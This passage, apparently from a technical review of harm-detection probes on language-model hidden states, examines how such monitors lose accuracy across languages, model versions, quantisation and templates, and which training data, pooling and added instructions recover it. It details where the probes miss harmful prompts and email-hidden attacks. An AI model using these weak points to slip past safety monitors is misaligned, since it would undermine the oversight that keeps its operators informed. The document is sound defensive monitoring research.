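On Gemma 2 2B, PR-AUC fell only slightly while macro-F1 fell sharply, which suggests that the threshold was poorly suited to the Russian texts. A classifier that gives every text the same label has a macro-F1 of 0.40 if that label is right two thirds of the time, so the low scores in the table could come from probes that gave nearly every Russian text the same label. Choosing a new threshold on Russian validation data might recover much of the macro-F1 loss for Gemma 2 2B.

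It would help less with the probes on the last layers, whose ranking also got worse. The three probes on earlier layers kept a PR-AUC of at least 0.851 in Russian, while the two on the last layers fell to 0.715 and 0.746. This fits with languages sharing more in the middle layers. The English results could not have revealed the problem, because the Gemma probe with the highest English PR-AUC did worst in Russian.

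According to the card, the better result on Gemma 3 4B comes from instruction tuning, but the choice of layer could also explain it. Both Gemma 3 rows in the card link to the pretrained model, so it is unclear which version produced which result. A practitioner who expects several languages should repeat the layer sweep with validation dialogues in each. Dialogues that switch language partway need their own test, since earlier turns in English could affect the hidden states of later turns in Russian.

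### After a change of model, precision or template

A probe's weights are meaningful only for the hidden states of the model it was trained on. In another Gemma generation, the 500th number in the hidden-state vector need not represent the same thing. The software may not warn about the mismatch. Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 4 E4B both produce vectors of 2,560 numbers, so a probe trained on one will run on the other but return meaningless scores.

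A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so an old probe may still partly work on it, which makes the probe's failure harder to notice. Llorente-Saguer's transfer test gives the clearest measurement of this on Gemma. A direction fitted on the base version of Gemma 3 1B still ranked prompts well on the instruction-tuned version but missed most harmful ones at a 1% false positive rate. The best layer to probe can also change. In *LLM Guardrails Probing*, it was layer 34 for one Gemma 3 4B entry and layer 16 for the other.

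Quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, changes each hidden state h by some error e. The probe's score before the sigmoid becomes

w·(h + e) + b = (w·h + b) + w·e

Random variation in w·e around zero adds noise to the scores, but if w·e has the same sign in most dialogues, it shifts most scores in one direction. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold gives 1% false positives. An upward shift of 0.5 raises the false positive rate to about 3.4%. AUROC doesn't change if harmful scores shift by the same amount, so it wouldn't show this increase. None of these studies measured the effect of quantisation on a harm probe, so the size of the shift on Gemma is unknown.

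Changing the template changes Gemma's input tokens, and even irrelevant text can affect classification. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a fact about the ocean, unrelated to the classification task, after each user message and used Gemma 4 12B's hidden state at the end of that fact. Average AUROC on held-out datasets rose slightly, by 1.3 points.

After any of these changes, the practitioner should run the same labelled dialogues through the old and new setups and compare the scores. If all the scores shift by the same amount, the threshold needs to be reset. For a new generation or fine-tune, refitting is the safer default. The labels remain usable, so the main work is running the dialogues through Gemma again to recompute the vectors.

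### How much broader data and better pooling recover

Defenders of probes can reply that Wang and colleagues tested an unusually weak setup, with one harmful dataset and one harmless one. Fomin's results on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, allow a rough comparison:

| Training data | AdvBench prompts caught | HarmBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% |
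| All of Fomin's datasets except the one tested | 90.8% | 42.8% |

Both studies used last-layer hidden states and neither trained on the dataset it tested, but their classifiers and many other details differed. The improvement on AdvBench is large, but the probe still misses more than half of the HarmBench prompts. Reading the last token of the assistant header instead of the user's message raised the share of HarmBench prompts caught from 43% to 65%, but lowered the share caught on a dataset of attacks hidden in emails from 71% to 29%.

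Training on more datasets does not guarantee good performance on new data. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested five probe designs on Llama 3.1 8B, using 29 datasets of single prompts. The single-token probe had an AUROC of 0.998 in ordinary cross-validation. When whole datasets were held out, AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 across the five designs. The choice of pooling therefore matters, but even the best design performed worse on held-out datasets than on familiar data. Pooling helped more with ordinary typing errors. It recovered nearly all the detection lost to errors clustered near the end of a message, but less when the errors were spread throughout.

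David and Fomin tested another remedy on Gemma 4 12B. After the user's message, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. They read the hidden state at the end of the instruction, then discarded the instruction so that it could not affect the reply. They held out whole datasets and compared harmful prompts from nine of them with a shared pool of harmless prompts. The instruction raised average AUROC by 3.2 points over a probe with no added text. An instruction to read carefully raised it by only 0.6 points, so asking for a classification accounts for most of the gain.

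The instruction also helped probes that pool over many tokens. Averaged over five wordings, the gain on Gemma was 1.7 points for attention pooling, 2.1 for mean pooling, 1.5 for the MLP probe and 4.5 for MultiMax. Each figure compares the same pooling method with and without the instruction, so it doesn't measure the benefit of pooling. In a separate test of transfer between sources, the instruction raised AUROC on Gemma from 0.74 to 0.93.

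It is unclear why this works. Asking for one of two meaningless labels, A or B, helped almost as much (2.7 points), even though that instruction never mentions harm, so David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. A developer can add the instruction after any turn, in the same way as the assistant header, so it is easy to try on dialogues. However, all these gains come from single prompts. A developer would need to repeat the held-out-source, rewriting and history tests on full dialogues to find out whether the instruction also reduces the use of shortcuts in them.
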